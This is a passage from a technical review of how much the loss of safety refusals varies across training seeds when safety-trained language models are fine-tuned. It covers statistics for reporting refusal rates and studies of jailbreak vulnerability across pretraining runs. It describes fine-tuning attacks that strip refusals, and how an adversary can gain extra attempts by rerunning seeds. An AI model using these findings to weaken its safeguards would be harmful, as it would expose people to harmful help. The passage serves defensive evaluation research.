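The Greek experiments give a closer parallel to refusals. In some of their logic questions, the model had to label a statement true, false or unknown. Changing the seed reduced one model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% but left its results on the other two classes unchanged. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift in how readily the model answers "unknown" instead of "true", not to a loss of reasoning ability. A model that can refuse a request also chooses between a cautious answer and a direct one, so a small shift in how readily it chooses the cautious one could plausibly change many refusals.

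### LoRA and full fine-tuning

A LoRA run starts from a random matrix that full fine-tuning does not have, so one might expect LoRA results to vary more. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with unusually many seeds, training small models of 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The models did not answer the prompts, so the study measures how accurately they identify harmful prompts and provides no direct evidence about refusals.

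The main comparison used 15 seeds for each method. LoRA had an average accuracy of 82.6% with a standard deviation of 1.99 points, and full fine-tuning had an average of 84.6% with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. LoRA's spread was about five times as large, mostly because of three poor runs.

The difference nearly disappeared after Alderete and colleagues chose both learning rates, which set the size of each training step, by the same search.

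| Model and task | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, conventional learning rates | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Encoder, learning rates chosen by search | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Decoder, classification layer | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Decoder, one-word verdict | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Decoder, verdict followed by a reason | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The figures are standard deviations in percentage points over 15 seeds per method, or nine in the last row. The encoder reads the whole prompt at once, and the decoder reads from left to right, as chat models do. On the decoder, LoRA's spread was at most twice that of full fine-tuning, and it was slightly smaller when the models also learned to give a reason. Alderete and colleagues did not search for better learning rates on the decoder, where doing so might also have narrowed the gap.

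The extra spread may be due to the learning rate. In the learning-rate search, LoRA's accuracy was almost flat at lower rates, had begun to fall at the conventional rate, and fell steeply above it. Full fine-tuning's accuracy was still flat at its own conventional rate. LoRA's runs may have scattered because their conventional rate was close to the point where accuracy drops steeply. This would be another threshold effect rather than an unavoidable result of the random matrix.

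"LoRA varies five times as much" would be a poor rule of thumb for refusals. Full fine-tuning does not remove the variation either. The TAR re-test changed all of the model's weights, and results still differed widely between data orders.

### Runs with the same seed

Even with a complete record of the seeds, someone else may not be able to repeat a run. Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, fine-tuned a small model, phi-1.5, on commonsense questions. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds. Islam had not switched on the software settings that force a graphics processor to do its sums in a fixed order, and without them rounding can differ between runs. During training, each rounding difference changes the weights slightly, later updates build on the changed weights, and the runs drift apart.

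The between-run variance is therefore itself a sum:

$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2=\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\sigma_{\text{hardware}}^2.$$

Repeating a run with the same seed estimates the variation from hardware, and changing the seed estimates the total variation. Islam concludes that the seed accounts for almost none of the variation, but three runs are too few to show that. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 0.24 from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.12 to 1.5. At the lower end, the seed would account for about three quarters of the variance. The result does show that fixing the seed does not guarantee the same model.

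Islam warns about comparing spreads from three runs. After three seeds, the variance of his method appeared to be 71 times that of a standard method, with a *p*-value of 0.03, but after six seeds the ratio was 1.2. In the earlier comparison under the longer attack, RepNoise's variance was about 80 times BECON's, also from three runs each, which is hardly stronger evidence than Islam's three-seed result. Under larger training steps the ratio was above 600, which is much harder to dismiss, and Qi and colleagues also found wide variation in RepNoise with five seeds.

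Hardware differences do not affect every set-up equally. When Alderete and colleagues repeated one full fine-tuning run with the same seed, the new model matched the old one exactly on every test item, although they caution that reruns are not guaranteed to match. Islam's spread of a quarter of a point would also be too small to matter in most comparisons of refusal rates. But his task was not refusal, and near a threshold, a tiny initial difference from either the seed or rounding might grow into a large one. If so, an adversary would get another chance to weaken refusals even by rerunning the same seed.

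The variation due to the seed can be divided further into the part from the adapter's starting values and the part from the order of the data. Researchers can separate the two by training with several sets of starting values, each combined with several data orders, and comparing how much the results vary with each factor. Lee and colleagues changed both at once, so readers cannot tell from their results which mattered more.

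## How to report refusal and compliance across seeds

Suppose that a researcher fine-tunes one safety-trained checkpoint five times, changing only the training seed, and gives each of the five models the same 200 harmful prompts. A judge sorts the answers as follows:

| Model | Refusal | Harmful help | Evasive | Incoherent | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 190 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.03 |
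| Run 1 | 104 | 80 | 12 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Run 2 | 76 | 110 | 10 | 4 | 0.55 |
| Run 3 | 70 | 120 | 8 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Run 4 | 44 | 140 | 10 | 6 | 0.70 |
| Run 5 | 40 | 150 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |

The average harmful-compliance rate over the five runs is 0.60. Readers will want to know how close that is to the average over all the seeds the researcher could have used.

### Why the run is the unit

Of 1,000 answers, 600 are harmful. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the harmful-answer rate would be √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 0.015, and the 95% interval would run from 0.57 to 0.63.

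Answers from the same run come from the same weights, and an answer from run 5 is much more likely to give harmful help than one from run 1. If all five models had the same underlying rate, random variation in the answers would give the measured rates a standard deviation of at most 0.035. The actual standard deviation is 0.137.

The correct calculation uses five numbers, one per run. With *k* runs, an average *m* and a standard deviation *s*, the 95% interval is

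$$m \pm t_{k-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where *t* is a multiplier that allows for having estimated *s* from few runs. It is 2.78 for five runs, so the interval runs from 0.43 to 0.77, more than five times as wide as the pooled one. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) calculates its intervals in this way from five LoRA runs per condition.

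The 1,000 answers estimate the average over seeds only about as precisely as 64 independent answers would. Testing each model on 2,000 prompts would narrow the pooled interval to 0.59–0.61 but would hardly change the correct interval.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same mistake with test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On one reading test, accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error. Miller's formula adds up the products of deviations within each group. With each run as a group, it gives a standard error of 0.055 for the five runs, compared with 0.061 from the *t* calculation. The formula is meant for many groups, so its estimate is slightly low with five, and it would also need the larger multiplier.

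The five models also answered the same 200 prompts. If those prompts happen to be unusually easy to refuse, all five compliance rates will be lower, and you can't detect this from the differences between runs. The *t*-interval is based on those differences, so it applies only to the average over seeds on these 200 prompts and doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

A claim about similar prompts in general needs a slightly wider interval. If average compliance varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the choice of prompts adds 0.3²/200 to the squared standard error, and the interval becomes 0.42 to 0.78. If each run had used fresh prompts, the *t*-interval would have included this uncertainty, but the spread across runs would no longer have measured the effect of the training seed alone.

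Resampling only the test questions leaves out the larger source of error in this example. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) averages each problem's result over seeds and then resamples the problems. It states that the resulting intervals do not include variation between training seeds, and it reports the comparison for each seed separately. All 15 combinations of model and seed favoured the same method, which is evidence of consistency across seeds that the intervals alone could not provide.

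### Standard deviation, standard error, range and interval

| Summary | Value for the five runs | What it describes | With more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.40 to 0.75 | the lowest and highest runs | can only widen |
| Standard deviation | 0.137 | how much individual runs differ | settles near the true spread |
| Standard error | 0.061 | the likely error in the average | shrinks |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.43 to 0.77 | plausible values for the average over all seeds | shrinks |

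If a paper reports "0.60 ± 0.06" without defining the 0.06, a reader may think that most runs fell between 0.54 and 0.66, when only two of the five did. According to the author checklist in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), authors should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, which source of variation it covers, and how they calculated it.

A developer who plans to train once would want a 95% range for the next run, which none of the four summaries gives. If rates follow a normal distribution, that range is *m* ± *t s*√(1 + 1/*k*), or 0.18 to 1.02. A rate of 1.02 is impossible, and the same checklist warns against symmetric error bars that extend past the possible values. A common remedy is to convert each rate *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), calculate the limits on that scale and convert them back. The limits are then 0.21 and 0.90, so five runs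 still allow only a rough prediction of the sixth.

The observed range describes completed runs but is easy to misread as a forecast for new ones. Fraser and colleagues, for example, draw their error bands from the lowest to the highest of five seeds. If seeds are random, a sixth run has a one-in-six chance of being the highest of the six and the same chance of being the lowest, so it has a one-in-three chance of falling outside the band.

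### How little three runs can say

If the researcher had stopped after three runs, the result would have depended on which three. Any three of the five runs give an average between 0.52 and 0.68 and a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.19. Runs 3, 4 and 5 would have given an interval from 0.49 to 0.87, while runs 1, 4 and 5 would have given one from 0.15 to 1.09, which again extends above the maximum possible rate of 1.

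These intervals are wide partly because the multiplier rises from 2.78 for five runs to 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. The 95% interval therefore extends 1.2 standard deviations on either side of the average with five runs, 2.5 with three and 9 with two. Going from three runs to five halves its typical width.

Three runs can support a claim about a very large effect, such as a near-total loss of refusals. But they give a poor estimate of the spread, and a fourth run would fall outside their range half the time. Even with five runs, the standard deviation of 0.137 is compatible with a true value from 0.08 to 0.39 if the rates follow a normal distribution.

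### An interval for a single run

A researcher with one run can still give a confidence interval for that model's refusal or compliance rate on similar prompts. The usual formula fails when refusals or harmful answers are very rare. If a model refuses none of 200 prompts, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, with the standard error calculated from *p* instead of from the observed rate. Writing *p̂* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of prompts and *z* for 1.96, the limits are

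$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% Wilson interval for 0 refusals out of 200 is 0 to 1.9%. For the 50% refusal rate that Akram and colleagues measured on ten prompts, it is 24% to 76%.

In the example, the Wilson interval is 0.33 to 0.47 for run 1 and 0.69 to 0.80 for run 5. Both are sound estimates for those two models, but neither contains 0.60, the average over the five runs. Either would therefore be badly misleading if presented as an interval for the effect of the fine-tuning.

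The formula assumes one answer per prompt. If the researcher samples several, Miller's rule is to average the answers to each prompt first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. In his example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Sampling more answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

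Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that would choose "yes" 51% of the time always chooses it. In a true-or-false example, this triples the variance from the choice of questions. For refusals, the same effect could exaggerate differences between seeds. If one run would comply with a prompt 45% of the time and another 55%, the first may always refuse at temperature zero and the second may always comply.

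Testing at temperature zero is still useful for finding out whether two seeds produced different models. To estimate how often users would get harmful help, a researcher needs to test at the temperature those users will use. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing every generation setting available to users.

### Resampling runs and prompts together

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, designed one for results that depend on both training seeds and test items. They had trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, with different seeds. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, would work like this for the five-run example:

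1. Draw five runs at random from the five, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200, also allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the average harmful-compliance rate of the drawn runs on the drawn prompts, using the same prompts for every run.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

Drawing whole runs keeps together the answers from each of the five models, and drawing whole prompts keeps together their answers to the same request. The method requires every label for every run, so other researchers can't use it if a paper publishes only averages.

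The bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are very few runs. In the example, resampling only the runs and keeping the prompts fixed gives an interval of 0.49 to 0.70, compared with 0.43 to 0.77 from the *t* calculation. With three runs, the bootstrap's 95% interval extends from the lowest run to the highest. If rates are symmetric around their average, that range misses the average one time in four. This matters far less with 25 seeds, the number Sellam and colleagues had. With five runs or fewer, the *t*-interval is safer, with an allowance for the choice of prompts if the claim extends beyond them.

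Sellam and colleagues' design for a fixed baseline suits measuring the drop in refusals from the starting checkpoint. That checkpoint is a single model, so the researcher resamples prompts for it but not seeds.

### When an average hides two groups

Five other runs might have had harmful-compliance rates of 0.45, 0.45, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70. Their average is 0.60 and their standard deviation is 0.137, as in the example, so the standard error and *t*-interval are also the same. But here the seed seems to lead to one of two outcomes, and no run is near the average.

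If runs fall into two groups rather than one, there may be no "typical" model with a rate of 0.60. A developer may be able to find out what separates the groups, or to train twice and keep the safer model. Such groups are most likely near the point where refusals collapse.

Five runs are too few to prove that the results fall into two groups, since five draws from a single bell curve often leave a gap. But readers can only notice that there may be two groups, or combine the results with later runs, if the paper lists every run's value, which takes one line per run.

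Individual values also show whether a few bad runs explain a difference between averages. In Alderete and colleagues' comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning, three low runs caused most of LoRA's extra spread but did not account for its lower average accuracy. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, and removing the most extreme runs left at least 76% of the gap between the averages.

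### Why ratios mislead near zero

In the example, average harmful compliance after fine-tuning is 20 times the starting checkpoint's rate. If the checkpoint had given harmful help on three prompts instead of six, the same runs would have produced a ratio of 40, but the difference would only have risen from 57 to 58.5 percentage points.

Relative measures of spread have the same problem. *Safety for Whom?* fine-tunes a Qwen model with LoRA to refuse manipulative political requests, so its runs add refusals instead of removing them. One version, trained only on refusals, gave these results over two seeds:

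| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | Standard deviation divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 0.0021 | 0.0010 | 48% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7000 | 0.0226 | 3% |

Across seeds, the unsafe-answer rate varied by a tenth of a percentage point, while the refusal rate on harmless requests varied by more than two points. By the measure in the last column, however, the unsafe-answer rate is far less stable. The paper also says that two seeds serve as a sensitivity check but cannot give a robust estimate of variance.

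Absolute differences between seeds also help in judging the paper's other results. Adding harmless political questions to the training data reduced needless refusals of similar questions from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also reduced refusals of the matching harmful requests from 91.9% to 87.7%. In the seed check, which covered three related versions, the largest differences between seeds on these two measures were 6.5 and 3.1 points, respectively. The 29-point drop in needless refusals is far larger than the seed difference, but the 4-point drop in refusals of harmful requests is not much larger, so its size is uncertain.

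A paper can give a ratio if it prints the counts beside it, because "halved harmful compliance" could mean a fall from 120 answers to 60 or from 4 to 2.

### Comparing two defences

Suppose defence A protected the checkpoint in the example. The researcher then protects another copy with defence B and fine-tunes it with the same five seeds.

| Seed | Compliance under A | Compliance under B | Difference |
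|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Standard deviation | 0.137 | 0.119 | 0.042 |

An interval on the difference is the right way to compare the defences, because their separate intervals can overlap even when one defence is better. Here the separate 95% intervals overlap heavily, at 0.43 to 0.77 for A and 0.36 to 0.66 for B, but applying the *t* formula to the last column gives a difference of 0.04 to 0.14 in favour of B. Treating the ten runs as unrelated, despite their shared seeds, gives −0.10 to 0.28, which includes zero.

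Pairing helps because a seed that raises compliance under one defence tends, in this example, to raise it under the other, and subtraction removes the shared part. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of rates, the variance of the difference is

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend pairing even when the researcher doubts that it will help. (They give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B, which is too large, because it is the variances that add.)

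Following the advice to pair runs by seed can widen the interval when there are few runs. Five pairs give a multiplier of 2.78, while the same ten runs treated as unpaired give about 2.31, so the paired interval is about 20% wider if the paired results turn out to be uncorrelated. With three seeds, it is 55% wider. The correlation may well be weak, because two defences start from different weights, which may respond differently to the same seed. In the repeated comparison of RepNoise and BECON, the seed that gave RepNoise its lowest rate gave BECON its highest.

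A sensible compromise is to use the same seeds for both defences and choose the analysis before seeing the results. Alderete and colleagues drew the seeds for both training methods from one list but calculated intervals that do not rely on pairing. If the two methods' results on the same seed are positively correlated, these intervals are only wider than necessary.

Pairing by prompt is usually safer, because different models tend to refuse the same requests. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. If two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance that the choice of prompts adds to the difference between their scores.

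A claim that two defences are equally good needs its own test, because an interval that includes zero may reflect too few runs. Alderete and colleagues decided in advance to count a difference within 2 percentage points as equivalent. At the usual learning rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.06 points, with a 90% interval from 1.17 to 2.95. The interval crossed the 2-point margin, so they called the result inconclusive. They would have concluded that the methods differed with a 1-point margin and that they were equivalent with a 3-point margin, so choosing the margin after seeing the results would have allowed either conclusion.

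### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs follows from the between-run spread σ and the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. For unpaired runs, the number needed for each defence is

$$k=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, the *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the formula becomes roughly 15.7σ²/δ².

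If the spread is 0.137, as in the example, and a difference of 10 percentage points would affect which defence a developer chooses, then *k* is 15.7 × 0.137²/0.10², or about 30 runs per defence. Detecting a 20-point difference would take 8 runs, and a 5-point difference would take 118. If paired seeds had a correlation of 0.5, 15 pairs would be enough to detect the 10-point difference. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, so it is wise to add one or two.

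Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this calculation for their Greek reasoning models, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three seeds. They would have needed about 11 seeds per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm a 3.2-point effect. The formula gives the same numbers when the chance of detection is set to 90%.

These run counts depend on the estimate of σ. If the true σ could be anywhere between 0.08 and 0.39, the 10-point comparison could need as few as 11 runs per defence or more than 240. A pilot of five runs can show that a comparison is easy or infeasible, but it can't determine precisely how many runs are needed.

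Bouthillier and colleagues instead suggest targeting the probability that one run of method A beats one run of method B. They recommend calling an improvement meaningful if this probability reaches 0.75, which for normally distributed rates corresponds to a difference of about 0.95σ. They calculate that detecting such an improvement with false positive and false negative rates of at most 5% takes 29 runs per method.

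They also simulated how often different rules go wrong, using spreads measured on five image, language and biology tasks. Accepting a difference between single runs only if it exceeded about 2σ produced false improvements about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real ones. Averaging 50 runs but keeping the 2σ threshold missed about 90% of real improvements. The threshold has to depend on the number of runs because averaging makes the results far more precise, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for that.

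Thirty runs per defence is beyond most budgets for large models but not for small ones. The subliminal-learning study completed about 1,094 rounds of data generation, LoRA training and testing in 518 GPU-hours, or 28 minutes per round. At that rate, 60 runs would take 28 hours on one consumer GPU.

### Matching the summary to the claim

| Claim | Summary | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| This particular model gives harmful help at a certain rate | its own rate, with a Wilson interval | run 1: 0.40 (0.33 to 0.47) |
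| Fine-tuning of this kind usually has a certain effect | average and spread over runs | 0.60, standard deviation 0.137 |
| An adversary with five attempts can get no further than this | highest compliance in five runs | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned models reliably keep refusing | share of runs whose refusal rate is below a preset level | 2 of 5 below 0.30 |

For a claim about one finished model, other seeds are irrelevant and the number of prompts matters most. Suppose questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, and two models' true rates on them have a correlation of 0.5. By Miller's formula, a test of 198 questions with one answer per question can then reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more. With ten answers per question, it could detect differences of about 7 points.

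A claim about ordinary use needs the average and the spread across seeds, while a claim about security needs the worst result, the number of runs it was taken from, and a retest of the worst model on new prompts. In the example, a sixth run would have a one-in-six chance of exceeding 0.75.

Researchers should choose the refusal rate below which a run counts as a failure before they see the results. The five runs in the example have refusal rates of 0.52, 0.38, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.20, so raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 doubles the number of failures from two to four. Five runs also give an imprecise estimate of the failure rate. With two failures, the 95% Wilson interval is 12% to 77%.

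How far these claims generalize depends on what varied between the runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found that any number of runs that varied only a model's starting values estimated a method's general performance, at best, about as well as two runs that also varied the data split and hyperparameter search. Five LoRA seeds on one dataset may therefore measure the effect of the seed well but still give a poor estimate of results on other datasets.

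### Failed runs and chosen checkpoints

When some runs break down, the best solution is to report the average harmful-compliance rate over the coherent runs together with the number of failed runs. Suppose a sixth run in the example had produced only gibberish. Its harmful-compliance rate would be zero, and including it would lower the average from 0.60 to 0.50, making the fine-tuning seem less damaging. Leaving it out without saying so would hide that one run in six failed.

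Two papers show how to report missing or excluded seeds briefly. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) lists the settings that have fewer than its usual three seeds, including one where the run with seed 42 diverged. Alderete and colleagues excluded one seed from two of their comparisons under a rule they had set beforehand, because more than 1% of its outputs reached the length limit.

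Choosing among saved checkpoints can also distort a comparison. If a researcher saves five checkpoints per run and reports the safest, part of each result's advantage is luck. *Safety for Whom?* compares most of its versions after the same number of passes through the data rather than at each one's best checkpoint. Alderete and colleagues estimated that picking the best learning rate on the test set could by itself add 1.03 points of accuracy, about as much as the gain they had measured. They switched to choosing it on separate data.

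### A reporting checklist

- What the seed varied: starting values, data order, training subset or test prompts, and what stayed fixed.
- The number of runs behind each result, including any result that rests on only one.
- Every failed or excluded run, with the reason and whether the rule for excluding it came first.
- Which checkpoint of each run the researcher tested, and how they chose it.
- Temperature, answers per prompt and sampling seeds.
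- The judge, its version and settings, and how it labels evasive answers.
- The starting checkpoint's results on the same prompts with the same judge.
- The share of incoherent answers in each run. Among Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three seeds, the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%.
- A table with one row per run, giving counts of refusals and harmful answers as well as rates.

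## What repeated runs show about a model's safety training

Ten fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint are ten tests of one safety-trained model. If refusals collapse in all ten, this kind of fine-tuning easily removes that model's refusals. The runs can't show that the developer's safety training method generally doesn't last, because they include only one model trained with it, and another might have held up better.

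Sellam and colleagues, studying the language model BERT, distinguish the artifact, which is the particular model tested, from the procedure that produced it. The procedure includes the architecture, the training data, the method of choosing starting values and the loss function. A result from one artifact may not hold for the procedure.

Suppose that a researcher wants to know the average refusal rate left after fine-tuning, over all the models that a safety-training method could produce. The researcher makes *a* pretraining runs, gives each of them *b* rounds of safety training with different seeds, and fine-tunes each resulting checkpoint *c* times. The variance of the average is then

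$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{pretraining}}^2}{a}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{safety}}^2}{ab}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{abc}.$$

More fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint reduce only the variance due to fine-tuning. If pretraining, safety training and fine-tuning each contribute a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, ten runs from one checkpoint give a standard error of 7.2 points. A researcher who calculated it from the spread of those ten runs would get only 1.6 points, because the runs all share the same pretraining and safety training. Ten separately pretrained and safety-trained models, fine-tuned once each, would give a standard error of 2.7 points.

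Few researchers have the compute for that. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain a one-billion-parameter model and about 30 to safety-train it.

### 150 models from 25 data recipes

Chang and colleagues avoided most of the pretraining cost by starting from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs. It covers 25 data recipes, each a way of choosing, filtering and mixing text, with three runs per recipe that differ only in the seed. They gave each of the 75 pretrained models the same safety training with two post-training seeds, producing 150 models.

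Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. These prompts wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get past refusals. The WildGuard classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not, which gave every model a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. If two models fail to refuse the same prompts, their profiles are highly correlated.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Spearman's correction removes the effect of this sampling noise. If the raw correlation between models *a* and *b* is *r*, the corrected correlation is

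$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}},$$

where ρ is a model's reliability, the correlation to expect between its profile and a second profile from 20 fresh answers per prompt. To estimate ρ, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into two halves and calculated the correlation *h* between the halves. Each half has only ten answers per prompt, so they converted *h* to the value for 20 answers, 2*h*/(1 + *h*).

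Twelve models trained with the same recipe had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.953. The correction raised the average correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, and from 0.767 to 0.811 between models from different runs. Chang and colleagues also retrained the twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the software divided the work among GPUs. The original and retrained models had a raw correlation of 0.945 and a corrected correlation of 0.9999, so the correction works as intended.

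These are the averages over all 25 recipes:

| Two models with | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| the same pretraining run, different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| the same recipe, different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| different recipes and different pretraining runs | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training with another seed hardly changed which jailbreaks worked. Repeating the pretraining on the same data changed this noticeably, and changing the data as well added only a little more. The sizes of these effects ranked in the same order in every recipe.

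The attack that works best on one model may not work best on another, even if both were pretrained on the same data. In one prompt collection with 91 attack templates, the most effective template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data.

Even repeating pretraining with the same seed does not reproduce a model's weak points. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with identical starting weights and data order. After safety training, the average correlation between models from these three runs was 0.844. This was much closer to the 0.814 for models pretrained with different seeds on the same recipe than to the 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Small rounding differences between GPU computations seem to be enough to produce a different model over a full pretraining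 run.

### Which requests and how many

A correlation is unaffected by any difference that applies equally to every prompt. If one model's rate of failing to refuse were exactly 10 percentage points higher than another's on every prompt, their profiles would correlate perfectly. Two models can therefore be weakest on the same prompts but have different overall refusal rates.

Chang and colleagues also safety-trained OLMo 2 1B. Changing only the order of the data in the second training step lowered the refusal rate on one set of prompts from 52.9% to 46.6%, but the profiles still had a correlation of at least 0.98.

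The variance shares given earlier are for variation in how often models fail to refuse. The data recipe accounts for 49% of that variation (95% interval 12–70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16–59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11–37%), though these estimates are imprecise. So the recipe matters much more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on.

If a researcher compared two recipes by testing one model from each, the result would contradict the ranking from all six models per recipe in 23.4% of comparisons. Estimating a recipe's average non-refusal rate from one model gives a standard error of 3.44 points, almost as large as the standard deviation of the averages across recipes, 3.5 points. Testing three models from separate pretraining runs, each safety-trained once, reduces the standard error to 1.99 points.

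We can also use the variance shares to estimate the error for other designs. The first and third rows below are from Chang and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from their variance shares (51%, 31% and 18%) before correction for the judge's errors.

| Models tested per recipe | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One | 3.44 points |
| Six from one pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | about 2.9 points |
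| Three from different pretraining runs | 1.99 points |
| Six from three pretraining runs | about 1.8 points |

Three models from separate pretraining runs are better than six from one run, because adding more post-training seeds to one run would never bring the error below about 2.7 points.

These figures may not hold for LoRA fine-tuning. The models had at most one billion parameters, the post-training seed set only the order of the data, and there was no randomly initialized adapter. Chang and colleagues tested the models after safety training, without fine-tuning them to weaken refusals. LoRA runs that remove half of a model's refusals might differ much more in which requests the model still refuses.

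The judge also made many mistakes, mostly by labelling refusals as compliance. Its average non-refusal rate was 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after a comparison with human labels. Still, human labels on four of the models confirmed that models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely, by 0.156 in raw correlation (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

### Models that match until further training

Differences in pretraining can also stay hidden until someone trains the model further. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model and continued pretraining each one on a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or discussions of harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. This final stretch was about 1% as long as the earlier pretraining. They then gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning, which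 taught them to refuse.

At that point the copies were within about one percentage point of each other on tests of refusal, instruction-following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained them on general preference data that did not target safety. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had ended its pretraining on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had ended on safety text. In a separate experiment that used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the losses were 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively.

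The web copy lost 32.2 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across three seeds. A researcher who had only that copy would have had a precise estimate of how this preference training affects refusals, but would not have known that a model with the same test scores would lose 8 points less. Equal refusal rates after safety training therefore do not guarantee equal losses later. The difference between the copies is not an estimate of random variation between pretraining runs, because the copies differed in their data.

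When two copies of a model were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, the one trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points on one set of harmful requests, and the other lost 12.7. The advantage of putting safety text last shrank as that text became a smaller share of pretraining, from 9.1 points at 1% to 3.0 (standard deviation 4.5) at 0.1% and about 0.5 at roughly 0.01%. Large models are pretrained on trillions of words, so a short final stretch of safety text may make little difference to them.

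Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside safety in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained small models on text about music and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Mixing some of the music text into pretraining barely changed how well the models predicted such text right after the music training, but the models pretrained this way forgot less of it during the chemistry fine-tuning. The study did not test refusals, but it adds to the evidence that testing models before fine-tuning can miss differences in what they will retain afterwards.

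### Whether lost refusals mean lost knowledge

When a model stops refusing, it may have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart but no longer refuse the harmful ones. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the original model. It is uncertain which of the two happens inside the model while the adapter is in place.

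In *Refusal Localizes*, Lee and colleagues investigated this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) as input. They trained the probe on the original model's activations to separate 200 harmful prompts from 200 benign ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned models, which had almost stopped refusing.

Lee and colleagues measured the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across six checkpoints, four network depths and three seeds, this chance ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached about 0.84, and the probe did better in 67 of the 72 cases. Most of these tests reused the probe's training prompts. With new prompts on the Llama model, the probe ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, while the word-only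 classifier reached 0.813.

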